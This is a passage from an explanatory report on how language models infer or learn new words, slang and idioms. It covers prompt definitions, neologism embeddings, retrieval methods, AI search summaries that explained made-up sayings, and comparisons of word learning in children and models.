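Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, looked more closely at how models use a definition. They told the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to interpret one familiar word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, the model might be told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, these instructions raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from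 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

A single odd usage without a definition, such as "The letter eats crumbs", had almost no effect. So a definition worked better than one example, at least for familiar words in this model. But if an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" followed the definition, the model went back to preferring "mouse". This is a reasonable response, since the sentence shows that "mouse" still means the animal.

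A model can also give a correct answer by copying a nearby example rather than applying the definitions. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a task designed so that the two methods give different answers. A prompt might define the endings "-or" as "big", "-um" as "one" and "-nak" as "many", and give "zud-or-um" as the expression for one big zud. Asked for many big wugs, a model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

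Of 17 open models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied the definitions. Training seems to matter more. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model further on documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them, it began to build the correct forms. Further training on natural text in which terms were defined and later used did not have this effect.

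These are small models, but stronger ones can have trouble too. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open models could internally represent new meanings from the prompt but still fail to use them in predictions. Even the best reasoning models they tested could not reliably use new patterns from the prompt.

### Following the rules of an invented language

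*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented languages rather than single words. The models were given descriptions of the rules but no example sentences. "Stochastic parrot" is a well-known label for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers chose rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text, so that familiar patterns would lead a model away from the right answer. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without reasoning.

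In one task, models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into digits and symbols according to a set of rules.

- 0 separates words, 8 means "cat", 9 means "to be" and 7 means a male parent.
- 3 stands for a pronoun, which is male or neutral unless marked otherwise.
- 5 makes a pronoun or parent female, but puts a verb in the past tense.
- 4 marks possession on pronouns, and 6 marks it on other words.
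- An exclamation mark on the verb indicates a positive emotion.

"Her" is therefore 354, "mother's" is 756, "cat" is 8 and "was happy" is 95!. With zeros between the words, the first sentence becomes 354075608095!, apart from a hyphen at the end.

Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o was next at 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero. On another translation task that used letters, all the models did better than random strings, and Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally translated perfectly.

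Another task tested whether models just repeat odd material from the prompt. Models were given a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. These pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story when it had to write an ordinary story despite the list, and 57% when it had to write one in a new language built from the pairs. The list was in the prompt both times, so its presence alone can't explain such a large difference.

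Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases and ideas from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated documents. They conclude that surface patterns can't fully explain the models' behaviour and that models can form some abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. They don't conclude that models reason or that models understand language as people do.

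Their conclusion is well supported, but it covers only part of what a model needs to handle new expressions. The prompts stated all the rules, so the models didn't have to work out any meanings from use. The results show that a model can handle a completely unfamiliar form if someone explains it fully, though only one of the models did this at all well with the strangest forms.

### Adding a new word to a finished model

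Unlike an explanation in the prompt, *neologism learning* adds a word permanently, without retraining the whole model. Hewitt and two colleagues proposed it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it in detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Give it an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, copied from an unrelated word.
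2. Collect questions that end with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. Pair them with answers that have the intended property, such as being one sentence long.
3. Adjust the embedding to make those answers more probable, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

If e is the new embedding, the simplest version of step 3 chooses the e that minimises

average of −log p(answer | question with the new token)

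which is the ordinary training loss, except that only e can change. Hewitt and colleagues got better results by also using the model's normal answers as examples of what to avoid. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, its output is exactly the same as before whenever the new token is absent.

They taught the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 seven words in this way, with 2,100 training examples for each. On average, a new word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its normal answers to the training answers. For five of the words, they also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training, which moved Gemma only 46% of the way. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, moved 96% of the way with ten examples and no training. A capable model may therefore gain little from a trained embedding except a shorter prompt.

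Gemma could sometimes describe what its new words meant without having been given a definition, but its descriptions were not always sensible. It described the word for one-sentence answers as Ancient Greek for "not" and gave "lack" as a synonym. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". A new word can therefore have a consistent effect on a model even when the model can't give a meaning that people would recognise.

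All seven words stood for kinds of answer, such as long, flattering or wrong ones, and the model could read the words but not write them. This is quite different from learning a word like "prepone" well enough to use it in a sentence.

### What the inference costs

Working out a meaning often takes extra computation. Lupyan and Yang found that reasoning models translated nonsense passages well, assistants without reasoning did so badly, and models without post-training could not do it at all. Qwen3 showed the same effect on the digit language, scoring 0.65 with reasoning and no more than 0.06 without it.

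Splitting the task into more steps doesn't always help much, however. In *Slang Context-based Inference Enhancement via Greedy Search-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer the meanings of 1,200 slang expressions from usage examples in Urban Dictionary. Their method uses five calls to a small Qwen2 model instead of one. The model picks a category for the expression, proposes three meanings, then checks each against the example. The average similarity in meaning between the model's answers and the dictionary's definitions rose only from 0.696 to 0.704.

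They report a much larger gain in word overlap with the definition, measured by F1, from 0.235 to 0.500. But F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, which they give as 0.363 and 0.411. It can't be higher than both, so the 0.500 must be a mistake.

Examples also take up space in the prompt. A few usage sentences, like those in the Chinese study by Zhao and colleagues, add very little. The ten-example prompts for Gemma and Gemini were far longer because each example included a normal answer as a contrast. Normal answers averaged about 780 words, so ten of them would add nearly 8,000 words to explain one new word.

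### A plausible meaning and the accepted one

A model can find a meaning for a new expression that fits the context perfectly but isn't what people mean by it. Similarly, o3's question about smoked beef made perfect sense, but the Reddit user had asked about bacon. An expression's accepted meaning is a convention that depends on how a whole community uses it, and a single passage contains only a little evidence of that use.

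Suppose a model has never met the word "doomscrolling" and reads this sentence:

"I was doomscrolling until two in the morning, and now I feel awful."

Here are two possible definitions:

- A: spending far too long reading bad news online
- B: spending far too long scrolling through anything online

Both meanings fit, because people stay up too late and feel awful afterwards in either case. The sentence is about equally likely under A and B, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one. If the writer adds that the news was all about earthquakes, B is still possible, because reading bad news is one way of scrolling through things online. But a sentence about doomscrolling cat videos would be strong evidence for B.

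More examples can help the model decide between A and B. Suppose, for illustration, that every sentence with the word would be about bad news if A were correct, but only half would be if B were correct. One sentence about bad news then doubles the odds of A over B, and ten independent sentences like this multiply them by 2^10, or 1,024. But the sentences need to come from different people, because ten posts by one person might only reflect that person's interest in bad news.

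Other ambiguities are easier to resolve. Cao and colleagues give the example of "dope", which can mean "cool" or "a stupid person". The word "a" is enough to tell "he's dope" from "he's a dope". When two definitions differ only in scope, like A and B, the expression usually has the same grammar and turns up in the same situations under either one. This may be one reason so many definitions in KoAGE were only partly right.

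Sometimes the context doesn't help, as in "She walked up to the bar and ordered an angel shot". More reasoning won't reveal the coded meaning, because the information isn't in the sentence. The model needs to see how other people use the phrase or read an explanation from someone who knows it.

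## Does web search solve the problem?

A search engine can supply the evidence that a single passage lacks. If a user asks about an angel shot, a model with web access can look for a page that explains the code. In this process, called *retrieval*, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. It works only if a suitable page exists and the search finds it. If no such page exists, the model has to detect that, which some systems have done badly.

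### From question to answer

Retrieval usually takes five steps.

1. Before anyone asks anything, a program collects pages, often cuts them into passages, and builds an index of what each one contains.
2. The model, or the software around it, turns the user's question into a query, such as "fossilflation meaning".
3. The search engine scores the passages by how well they match the query and ranks them.
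4. Software copies the highest-ranked passages into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

When the model writes its answer, it can still draw on its weights, so the answer may include statements that no retrieved passage supports. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, cite web pages, but an analysis reported by Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* found that the cited pages did not support one claim in nine.

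### Matching words and matching meanings

*Keyword search* looks for pages that contain the words of the query. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the classic scoring formula, BM25:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / [f(t) + k · (1 − b + b · length/average length)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query, and f(t) is the number of times t occurs on the page. The settings are usually b = 0.75 and k between 1.2 and 2. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for words that occur on fewer pages.

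A search program can find the right pages for a rare word without any information about what the word means. For example, an index might hold a million pages, of which ten contain "fossilflation" (rising fossil fuel prices) and 100,000 contain "meaning". A simple version of IDF is the natural logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word, which gives 11.5 for "fossilflation" and 2.3 for "meaning". On a page of average length, with k = 1.2, the rest of the formula equals 1 for a word that occurs once and never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs. A page of that length that mentions "fossilflation" once therefore scores at least 11.5, while one without it can't score more than about 5.1.

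*Embedding search* converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Suppose, for illustration, that each list has two numbers, one for how much a text is about prehistoric remains and one for how much it is about prices. If "fossilflation" wasn't in the program's training data, the program might base the query's numbers mainly on "fossil" and produce (0.9, 0.3). A page that explains the word might be (0.2, 0.9), and a page called "What is a fossil?" might be (1.0, 0.1). Cosine similarity, a common measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, is 0.51 for the first page and 0.98 for the second, so the search returns the page about fossils instead of the one that explains the word.

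Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a good embedding program might also capture the resemblance to "inflation". But the program is also a trained model with its own cutoff, so a recent coinage can be missing from its training data as well as from that of the model that writes the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists terminology missing from the embedding program's training data among the cases where keyword search still works better.

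Keyword search has the opposite weakness. It misses pages that express the same idea in other words. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), keyword search ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, a set of human-written questions about research papers. Someone who has forgotten the word "fossilflation" and searches by describing its meaning may do better with embeddings.

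Keyword search also loses its advantage when an old word has a new sense. "Ice" occurs on so many pages about frozen water that matching the word does little to find the few about petrol cars parked in charging spaces. The user or the model has to add a distinctive word to the query, such as "charger".

### Rare names in embedding search

The best-known evidence against embedding search is now mainly of historical interest. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) asked simple questions about named people, places and things, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR, an embedding program, returned a passage with the answer in its top 20 results for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for keyword search. On a popular set of questions like those in its training data, DPR did better than keyword search, by 80.1% to 64.4%.

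DPR did well with the most common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer. However, it could handle unfamiliar names once it had seen the type of question being asked. Training it on birthplace questions about other people raised its score on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with keyword search.

Newer work suggests that embedding programs still have gaps, though it tests rarity less directly. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took pairs of related Wikipedia subjects, such as Romanesque architecture and a particular church, and checked whether a search for one ranked the other in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever, a standard embedding program, succeeded only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. ReasonIR, a more specialised program, did much better. Every program they tested had some subjects that were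 consistently hard to find. Adding background information about these subjects to the documents before indexing improved results, so an organisation could probably make its own jargon easier to find in the same way.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), by contrast, found that embedding programs strongly favour exact matches, so they may rank a passage that spells a name as the query does above one that uses another name for the same thing. This bias is generally a fault, but it should help when the user has typed a rare word exactly.

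The most recent comparison, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested keyword search and embedding search on computer code, which is full of rare names. Given a description of a change, each method had to find the files that programmers had edited to make it. The study found that embedding search's advantage came from test conditions that put keyword search at a disadvantage and from queries that lacked the rare names used in the code. When a language model guessed some of those names and added them to the query, keyword search improved from 0.498 to 0.613 on one set of 472 queries, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Embedding search scored 0.532 with the original queries. Combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone.

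None of these experiments used neologisms. But a user who asks about a neologism has already typed the rare word, which is when keyword search works best.

### When a page explains the expression

If search finds an explanation, the model mostly has to read and summarise it. Kim and colleagues tested how much search helps in a separate part of the KoAGE study. They gave three models Korean words newer than each model's cutoff and let each use its own company's web search. The table shows the percentage of exact definitions.

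| | Words | Word alone | With one usage sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped all three models far more than a usage sentence did, but they still failed to give an exact definition for 30–48% of the words. In many of these cases, the definition was partly right. GPT-5.6 sol's definitions were exact for 70% of the words and partly right for another 23%, and it gave a wrong answer or none for only 7%.

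With search, each model defined more of the new words than it had of the older words from memory. GPT-5.6 sol, for example, had defined 57.5% of the older words from memory. The researchers did not report how the models did on older words with search, so this comparison doesn't show that new words had become easier than old ones.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to too little searching. The models received words in batches of five, and Gemini averaged only 1.8 queries per batch, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.6 sol and 5.8 for Claude. Gemini also had the lowest score. A single query can cover several words, but Gemini probably didn't look up every word.

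Search would probably do worse on slang in general than on this word list, because Kim and colleagues found many of the words through web searches. Some of those searches were for phrases such as "the neologism X", and pages that use such phrases often explain the word. Slang from private chats would be harder to find. The samples are also small, so GPT-5.6 sol's 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

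### When people use it but nobody explains it

A search may find only posts that use the expression without defining it. The model then has to infer the meaning from context, but it can compare several people's uses instead of relying on one passage.

But the model has to receive those posts. In the "fossilflation" example, a page that contains both "fossilflation" and "meaning" outranks a similar page that contains only "fossilflation". If software copies only the top few results into the input, the model may never receive informative uses of the word that rank lower.

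The Korean results suggest that a usage sentence can provide evidence that search misses. For nine of the 46 words that were new to all three models, no model could give an exact definition with search. But at least one model could define two of those nine from the usage sentence the researchers supplied. A user who has the original message should therefore paste it in rather than rely on search alone.

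When few pages mention an expression, a single bad page can also strongly affect the answer. Google (2024) described this problem after early mistakes in AI Overviews. One overview had relied on one of the only websites that addressed the question. Others had repeated jokes from discussion forums, including advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. A search for a new word may find only a joke definition, without the many serious ones that would outnumber it for a common word.

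### When no page contains it

In April 2025, people discovered that Google would explain sayings they had just made up. In *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, Tangermann traces the discovery to the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, who searched for the meaning of phrases such as "peanut butter platform heels". The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Google's AI Overview, it meant that you can't trick the same person twice.

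Journalists and bloggers soon found more examples. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* describes a search for "You can't golf without a fish". The AI Overview interpreted it as a riddle about needing the right equipment and suggested that the fish might be a golf ball because of its shape. When Tangermann tried "the bicycle eats first", one answer was about cyclists eating enough carbohydrates and another was about learning to balance. An established idiom would probably not get two such unrelated explanations.

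Web search can make an invented explanation look more credible by adding citations to it. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder". The page cited in the answer did not contain the phrase but explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk". The software blogger Simon Willison made up "a swan won't prevent a hurricane" and received a detailed explanation with two links, one about Hurricane Milton and the other about "black swans", a term for rare and unexpected events. In both cases, the search returned familiar text that resembled the phrase.

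The search results also contained evidence that the sayings were not established. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) notes that the same results page reported no matches for the exact phrase. The summary above that notice still presented the phrase as an idiom.

### A reasonable reading is not an existing saying

The error in the badger explanation was the claim that the saying existed. The interpretation itself is plausible, because "lick" can mean "defeat" and the sentence has the form of a warning against trying the same thing twice. A person who heard a stranger say it might well understand it that way.

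A better answer would separate the two claims: "I can't find this saying, but it could mean that you can't trick someone twice." This is harder when the user asks what the saying means, because the question implies that it has an established meaning. But a model that accepts this implication is guessing about a convention, much as it would be guessing at a birthday missing from its training data.

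The model should also not declare that a saying doesn't exist just because a search finds nothing. How much an empty search proves depends on where the expression is supposed to come from. Suppose there is an even chance that a saying is genuine, and that search never finds an invented one. If search finds 95% of genuine old proverbs, an empty result lowers the chance that a supposed old proverb is genuine to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If search finds only 30% of genuine slang from private group chats, an empty result still leaves a chance of 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or about 41%. These percentages are invented, but a supposed old proverb with no trace online is clearly more suspicious than supposed group-chat slang with no trace.

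### Has Google fixed it?

Google had already promised in 2024 to show fewer AI Overviews for nonsensical queries. In the statement that Android Authority published in April 2025, Google said its systems look for the most relevant results even when a search has a "false premise" and the web has little on the subject. It called such gaps "data voids" and said it had made changes so that AI Overviews appear for them less often.

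In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, published in October 2026, Schwartz reports that AI Overviews still appear when no page matches a query. When Schwartz searched for a random string of letters, Google answered that it might be "a typo or random keyboard input" and invited another question. That response is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the original problem persists, because Schwartz didn't test an invented saying. Unlike a random string, an invented saying has a plausible meaning that an AI Overview could offer. A fair test would need new sayings, because many web articles now explain that the badger saying is made up.

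### Telling real idioms from fabricated ones

*FFE-HALLU* tests directly whether models accept invented expressions. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, created 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs of four kinds:

- a real saying with one word changed, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", where the original has "moon";
- a real saying with its meaning reversed, such as "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy";
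- a new sentence that imitates the structure of Persian proverbs;
- a new sentence built around Persian customs, historical figures or symbolic objects.

Two native speakers checked that the fakes did not appear in dictionaries or natural usage. The researchers then asked six models whether each expression was real and, separately, whether it was fake. The table shows the percentage of fakes that each model accepted as real.

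| | Wording with more errors | Wording with fewer errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0 | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5 | 45.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Results differed widely between the two wordings, which suggests that some models tended to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes with one wording and only 3.5% with the other, so the lower figure is weak evidence that it recognised them as fake. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which question was which, so it isn't clear which answer the models tended to give.

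A more serious limitation is that every expression in this task was fake. A model that rejected every Persian idiom, real or invented, would get a perfect score. GPT-4.1's low acceptance rates therefore don't prove that it can distinguish real idioms from fake ones, although the high rates for Claude 3.7 and Gemma 3 do show a weakness. All six models are also well behind current ones.

In another task in the benchmark, models had to supply a genuine idiom for a given meaning. Qwen3-235B had rejected most of the fake idioms, but 69.5% of the expressions it supplied were literal phrases or inventions. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 20.5%.

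Hosseini and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the answers in this task and in a translation task, with web search enabled. The markers classified each answer as a correct idiom, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or not an idiom. Search made their marking more consistent, but they agreed with the human annotators on only 58–79% of the answers, depending on the marker, the task and the model that wrote the answer. Even with search, GPT-4.1 often mistook invented expressions for real idioms with the wrong meaning.

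## Do models need more examples than people to learn a word?

A new pupil at a school may hear classmates use a slang word a few times and then start using it, even if no dictionary or web page explains it. People often have this ability in mind when they argue that language models are bound to lag behind on new expressions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New expressions come with few examples.
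2. People can learn a word from a few examples.
3. Language models need many examples.
4. Language models therefore do worse than people on new expressions.

*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner gains from a given number of examples. A model can learn either by changing its weights in training or by reading its input. The argument that models fail on new expressions because their sample efficiency is low therefore holds only if its premises are about the same kind of learning.

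### Few examples or none

New words start out rare, which helps explain why models in the KoAGE study by Kim and colleagues did better on words that had been in use longer. But some new expressions soon become common. "Long covid" must have gone from no examples to a very large number within a year or two.

A word coined after a model's cutoff has no examples in the training text. Even a learner that needs only one example will fail on such a word, so the drop in scores at the cutoff is not evidence of low sample efficiency. Low sample efficiency can only explain failures on words that are in the training text but rare.

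Even for those words, a person may have had more examples than the model. A teenager can hear a slang word every day for months while it appears on only a few web pages.

### How many examples do people need?

*Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013), a review of research on children's memory, describes the classic evidence that people learn words quickly. Carey and Bartlett asked three-year-olds to bring "the chromium one", not the red one. After seven to ten days, 8 of the 19 children could pick out the right object from nine. Only about two would have done so by guessing, so some children had learned something from a very brief exposure, but most had not.

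Many later experiments tested children straight after teaching them a word, which shows whether they understood it but not whether they will remember it. Vlach and Sandhofer tested three-year-olds again later. About 70% understood the new word immediately, just over 30% after a week and just over 10% after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name several times and had the children say it, just over 60% still understood the word after a month.

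Adults don't always learn words quickly either. *Learning new word meanings from story reading* reports that adults who read stories giving familiar words new meanings recalled 62.1% of those meanings immediately afterwards, compared with 85.2% when they studied the meanings deliberately. An earlier study found almost the same result, 63.5%, after eight exposures. *The Effect of Number and Presentation Order of High-Constraint Sentences* cites different studies' estimates that people reading in a second language need at least 8, more than 10 or more than 20 encounters to learn a word.

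Seeing a new word more often doesn't always help people learn it. *Learning new words through reading* cites an earlier study by Hulme and colleagues, in which people recalled more meanings as exposures rose from two to eight. The newer study found no such effect, perhaps because its exposures came close together in short paragraphs instead of being spread through a long story.

Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimate in *How Many Words Do We Know?* that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms such as plurals. That is nearly six new words a day since birth. Adults then learn about one more every two days until age 60. But a word can count as known here even if the person knows only that it exists.

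People can form a rough first idea of a word's meaning from a few examples, but they usually need more exposures or some help to remember the word and recall its meaning. This matters when comparing people with models, because only exact definitions count as correct in tests such as KoAGE.

### The data gap

The usual evidence that models need many examples is the sheer amount of text in their training. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30–40 million words as an approximate upper bound on what a child hears by the age of three. Two other figures suggest that a typical child hears less:

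- Frank's own estimate of 561,000 words a month comes to about 20 million in three years.
- Recordings in *Growing Up in a Digital World* contained an average of 17,267 adult words a day near two-year-olds, which would be about 19 million in three years.

For models, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites a disclosed figure of 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3. At 0.555 words per token, the rate that Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.1, this is about 20 trillion words. The rate for Qwen3 will be somewhat different, but the ratio is enormous in any case:

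20 trillion / 40 million = 500,000

At 561,000 words a month, a child would take about three million years to hear as much.

We can't infer much from this total about how many examples a model needs to learn one word. If a word makes up one in a million words of both kinds of input, the child hears it 40 times by the age of three and the model reads it 20 million times. If a word is a thousand times rarer, the child probably never hears it and the model reads it 20,000 times. The model might have learned either word long before the end of training. The gap also explains why models know so many obscure words that most people have never seen or heard.

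Developers also use more text than they have to. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that a small model trained on extra text can be cheaper overall than a larger one, because it costs less to run after training. Part of the need for data comes from the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) matched an ordinary training method with 5.17 times less data by making repeated passes over the text, restraining the weights more strongly and combining several models. That experiment used only 200 million tokens, although the researchers predict a similar saving at larger scales. Dividing the 500,000-fold gap by 5.17 still leaves a factor of nearly 100,000.

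### Children learn faster as they go

Frank compared how quickly children and models learn individual words. The data on children came from the MacArthur-Bates inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The study included 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three completed checklists. Three of the datasets were in American English, one was in Norwegian and one was in Japanese.

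Earlier researchers had compared learning a word to filling a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops get bigger as the child grows. The probability that a child says a particular word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. At an age of t months, that ability is

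θ = ξ + κ · log(t/18) + log H

- ξ (xi) is how efficiently this child learns, measured at the reference age of 18 months.
- κ (kappa) is the acceleration exponent, which also varies between children.
- H is the number of waking hours in a month, fixed at 365.

It is easier to see what κ does by converting the probability into odds:

odds of saying the word = H · e^(ξ − δ) · (t/18)^κ

If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, and so to the amount of speech the child has heard. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months. By 24 months, the odds have risen by a factor of 24/18, and the probability is about 13%. If κ is 12 instead, the odds rise by a factor of (24/18)^12, or about 32, and the probability is 78%.

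Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records. With κ fixed at 1, the formula fitted far worse. It predicted that children would learn the checklist words between the ages of 5 months and 21 years, whereas the accelerating version predicted ages between 14 and 35 months.

### The tenth word and the thousandth

Suppose, for illustration, that a child says a tenth word at 15 months and a thousandth at 30 months. Since the odds grow as t^κ, one more month of listening raises them by an amount roughly proportional to t^(κ − 1). With κ = 12, a month of listening at 30 months raises the odds by 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much as a month at 15 months. The child could therefore learn the thousandth word from far fewer exposures than the tenth, even if both were equally difficult. With κ = 1, a month of listening would raise the odds by the same amount at either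 age, and the thousandth word would take as many exposures as the tenth.

Frank's examples are less extreme than the arithmetic but go in the same direction. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

The formula can't hold for a whole lifetime, because it would make a month of listening at age 20 count 100 billion times as much as a month at age two. It describes a period of rapid growth in early childhood, and the exponent must fall later.

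### The same test on GPT-2

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversations between children and adults, roughly the amount a three-year-old has heard. Frank tracked the surprisal of 609 words from the checklists. As a model learned a word, the word's surprisal fell along an S-shaped curve, whose steepness gives κ for that word.

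These values clustered around 1. The models read the same text up to 20 times, whereas a child keeps hearing new speech, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words, and again found no acceleration.

Using different methods for children and models doesn't seem to explain the result. When Frank applied the models' method to the children's records, the children's values were well above the models' in all five sets. In two of the American English sets, the typical values were about 8 and 10, even before correcting for averaging over children.

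The models' overall progress shows the same pattern. For a model trained on D words, the average surprisal L of the checklist words followed

L(D) = E + B/D^β

where E is the part that no amount of data would remove, B is a constant, and β was about 0.32. Each doubling of the data therefore removed about 20% of the surprisal that was still removable. The percentage was the same whether the model had read one million words or ten million. For children, the corresponding percentage rose with experience.

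### Why might children accelerate?

Frank suggests two kinds of explanation. One is that children get more out of each sentence as their memory improves and they process speech faster. The other is that they use the language they already know to work out new words. For example, a child who knows "cup" and sees a cup and a whisk can guess what "whisk" means in "pass me the whisk".

The records can't separate these explanations, because κ measures growth with age and everything that improves with age contributes to it, including the ability to pronounce words. Parents report what children say, and a child may understand "book" long before saying it, so some of the measured acceleration could be in speaking rather than in learning meanings.

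The models are tested differently from children. A fall in surprisal shows that a model predicts a word better, not that it could define the word or use it to refer to something. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. The results are good evidence that ordinary text prediction doesn't make small models speed up at learning words as children do, but Frank did not test whether a model that has read trillions of words learns the next word faster.

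### Rare words in a larger corpus

*LongTail-Swap* gives some reason to think that models may need more examples than people to learn a word. The test uses nouns and verbs that occur a known number of times in a model's training text. A language model writes a sentence for each of two equally rare words, and a program swaps the words to make two bad sentences. An example with common words would be changing "The cat is sleeping on the mat" to "The boat is sleeping on the mat". The model under test passes if it gives the original sentences a higher probability. Two further tests swap different forms of the same word to check grammar. Guessing would score 50%.

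The researchers tested eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. These corpora come from BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train models on limited amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's version, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

On the test of meaning, accuracy was 32 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones in models trained on 10 million words, and 29 points lower in the other models. Scores on words that occurred only once were still generally above chance. In the small corpus, this was true even of a model that treated every word as a single token and so couldn't use fragments of a word to infer its meaning. That model had learned something about these words from one sentence each, though it may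 have been trained on each sentence several times.

Averaged over all the tests, models also did better on words that had occurred the same number of times when they had trained on the larger corpus. A word that occurred four times among 100 million words was easier for them than one that occurred four times among 10 million. Other text apparently helps a model learn a word, much as a child's existing vocabulary might help the child.

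The one exception was the model with whole-word tokens, which fell to chance on words that occurred once in the larger corpus. The researchers suggest that a model of fixed size can't retain so many rare words.

### Do the two results conflict?

Frank found no acceleration in models, while *LongTail-Swap* found that a larger corpus makes a fixed number of examples more useful. A simple formula shows how both can be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's evidence about a word grows as

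n^0.8 · D^0.2

where n is the number of times the word occurs and D is the size of the corpus. If n stays fixed and D becomes ten times as large, the evidence grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. That would be the benefit in *LongTail-Swap*. In Frank's experiment, however, a larger sample also contains more occurrences of each word, so n grows in proportion to D. The evidence then grows as D^(0.8 + 0.2), which is an exponent of exactly 1.

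So the results are compatible. Other text can make each example more useful to a model, but by much less than the exponent of about 12 for children would require.

Some of the benefit in *LongTail-Swap* may also come from better understanding of the other words in the test sentence, which a model gains by reading more text. For example, a model that has learned more about "sleeping" can more easily reject "The boat is sleeping on the mat", even if it knows no more about boats.

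The designs' performance also differed much more on rare words than on common ones. On the test of meaning in the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words. The number of examples a model needs therefore depends partly on its design.

### Grammar needs less data than meaning

A grammatical pattern such as "this dog" and "these dogs" recurs with thousands of different words, so even a small corpus has many examples of it, whereas most individual words appear only a few times. If models are limited by the number of examples, they should need much less text to learn grammar than to learn word meanings.

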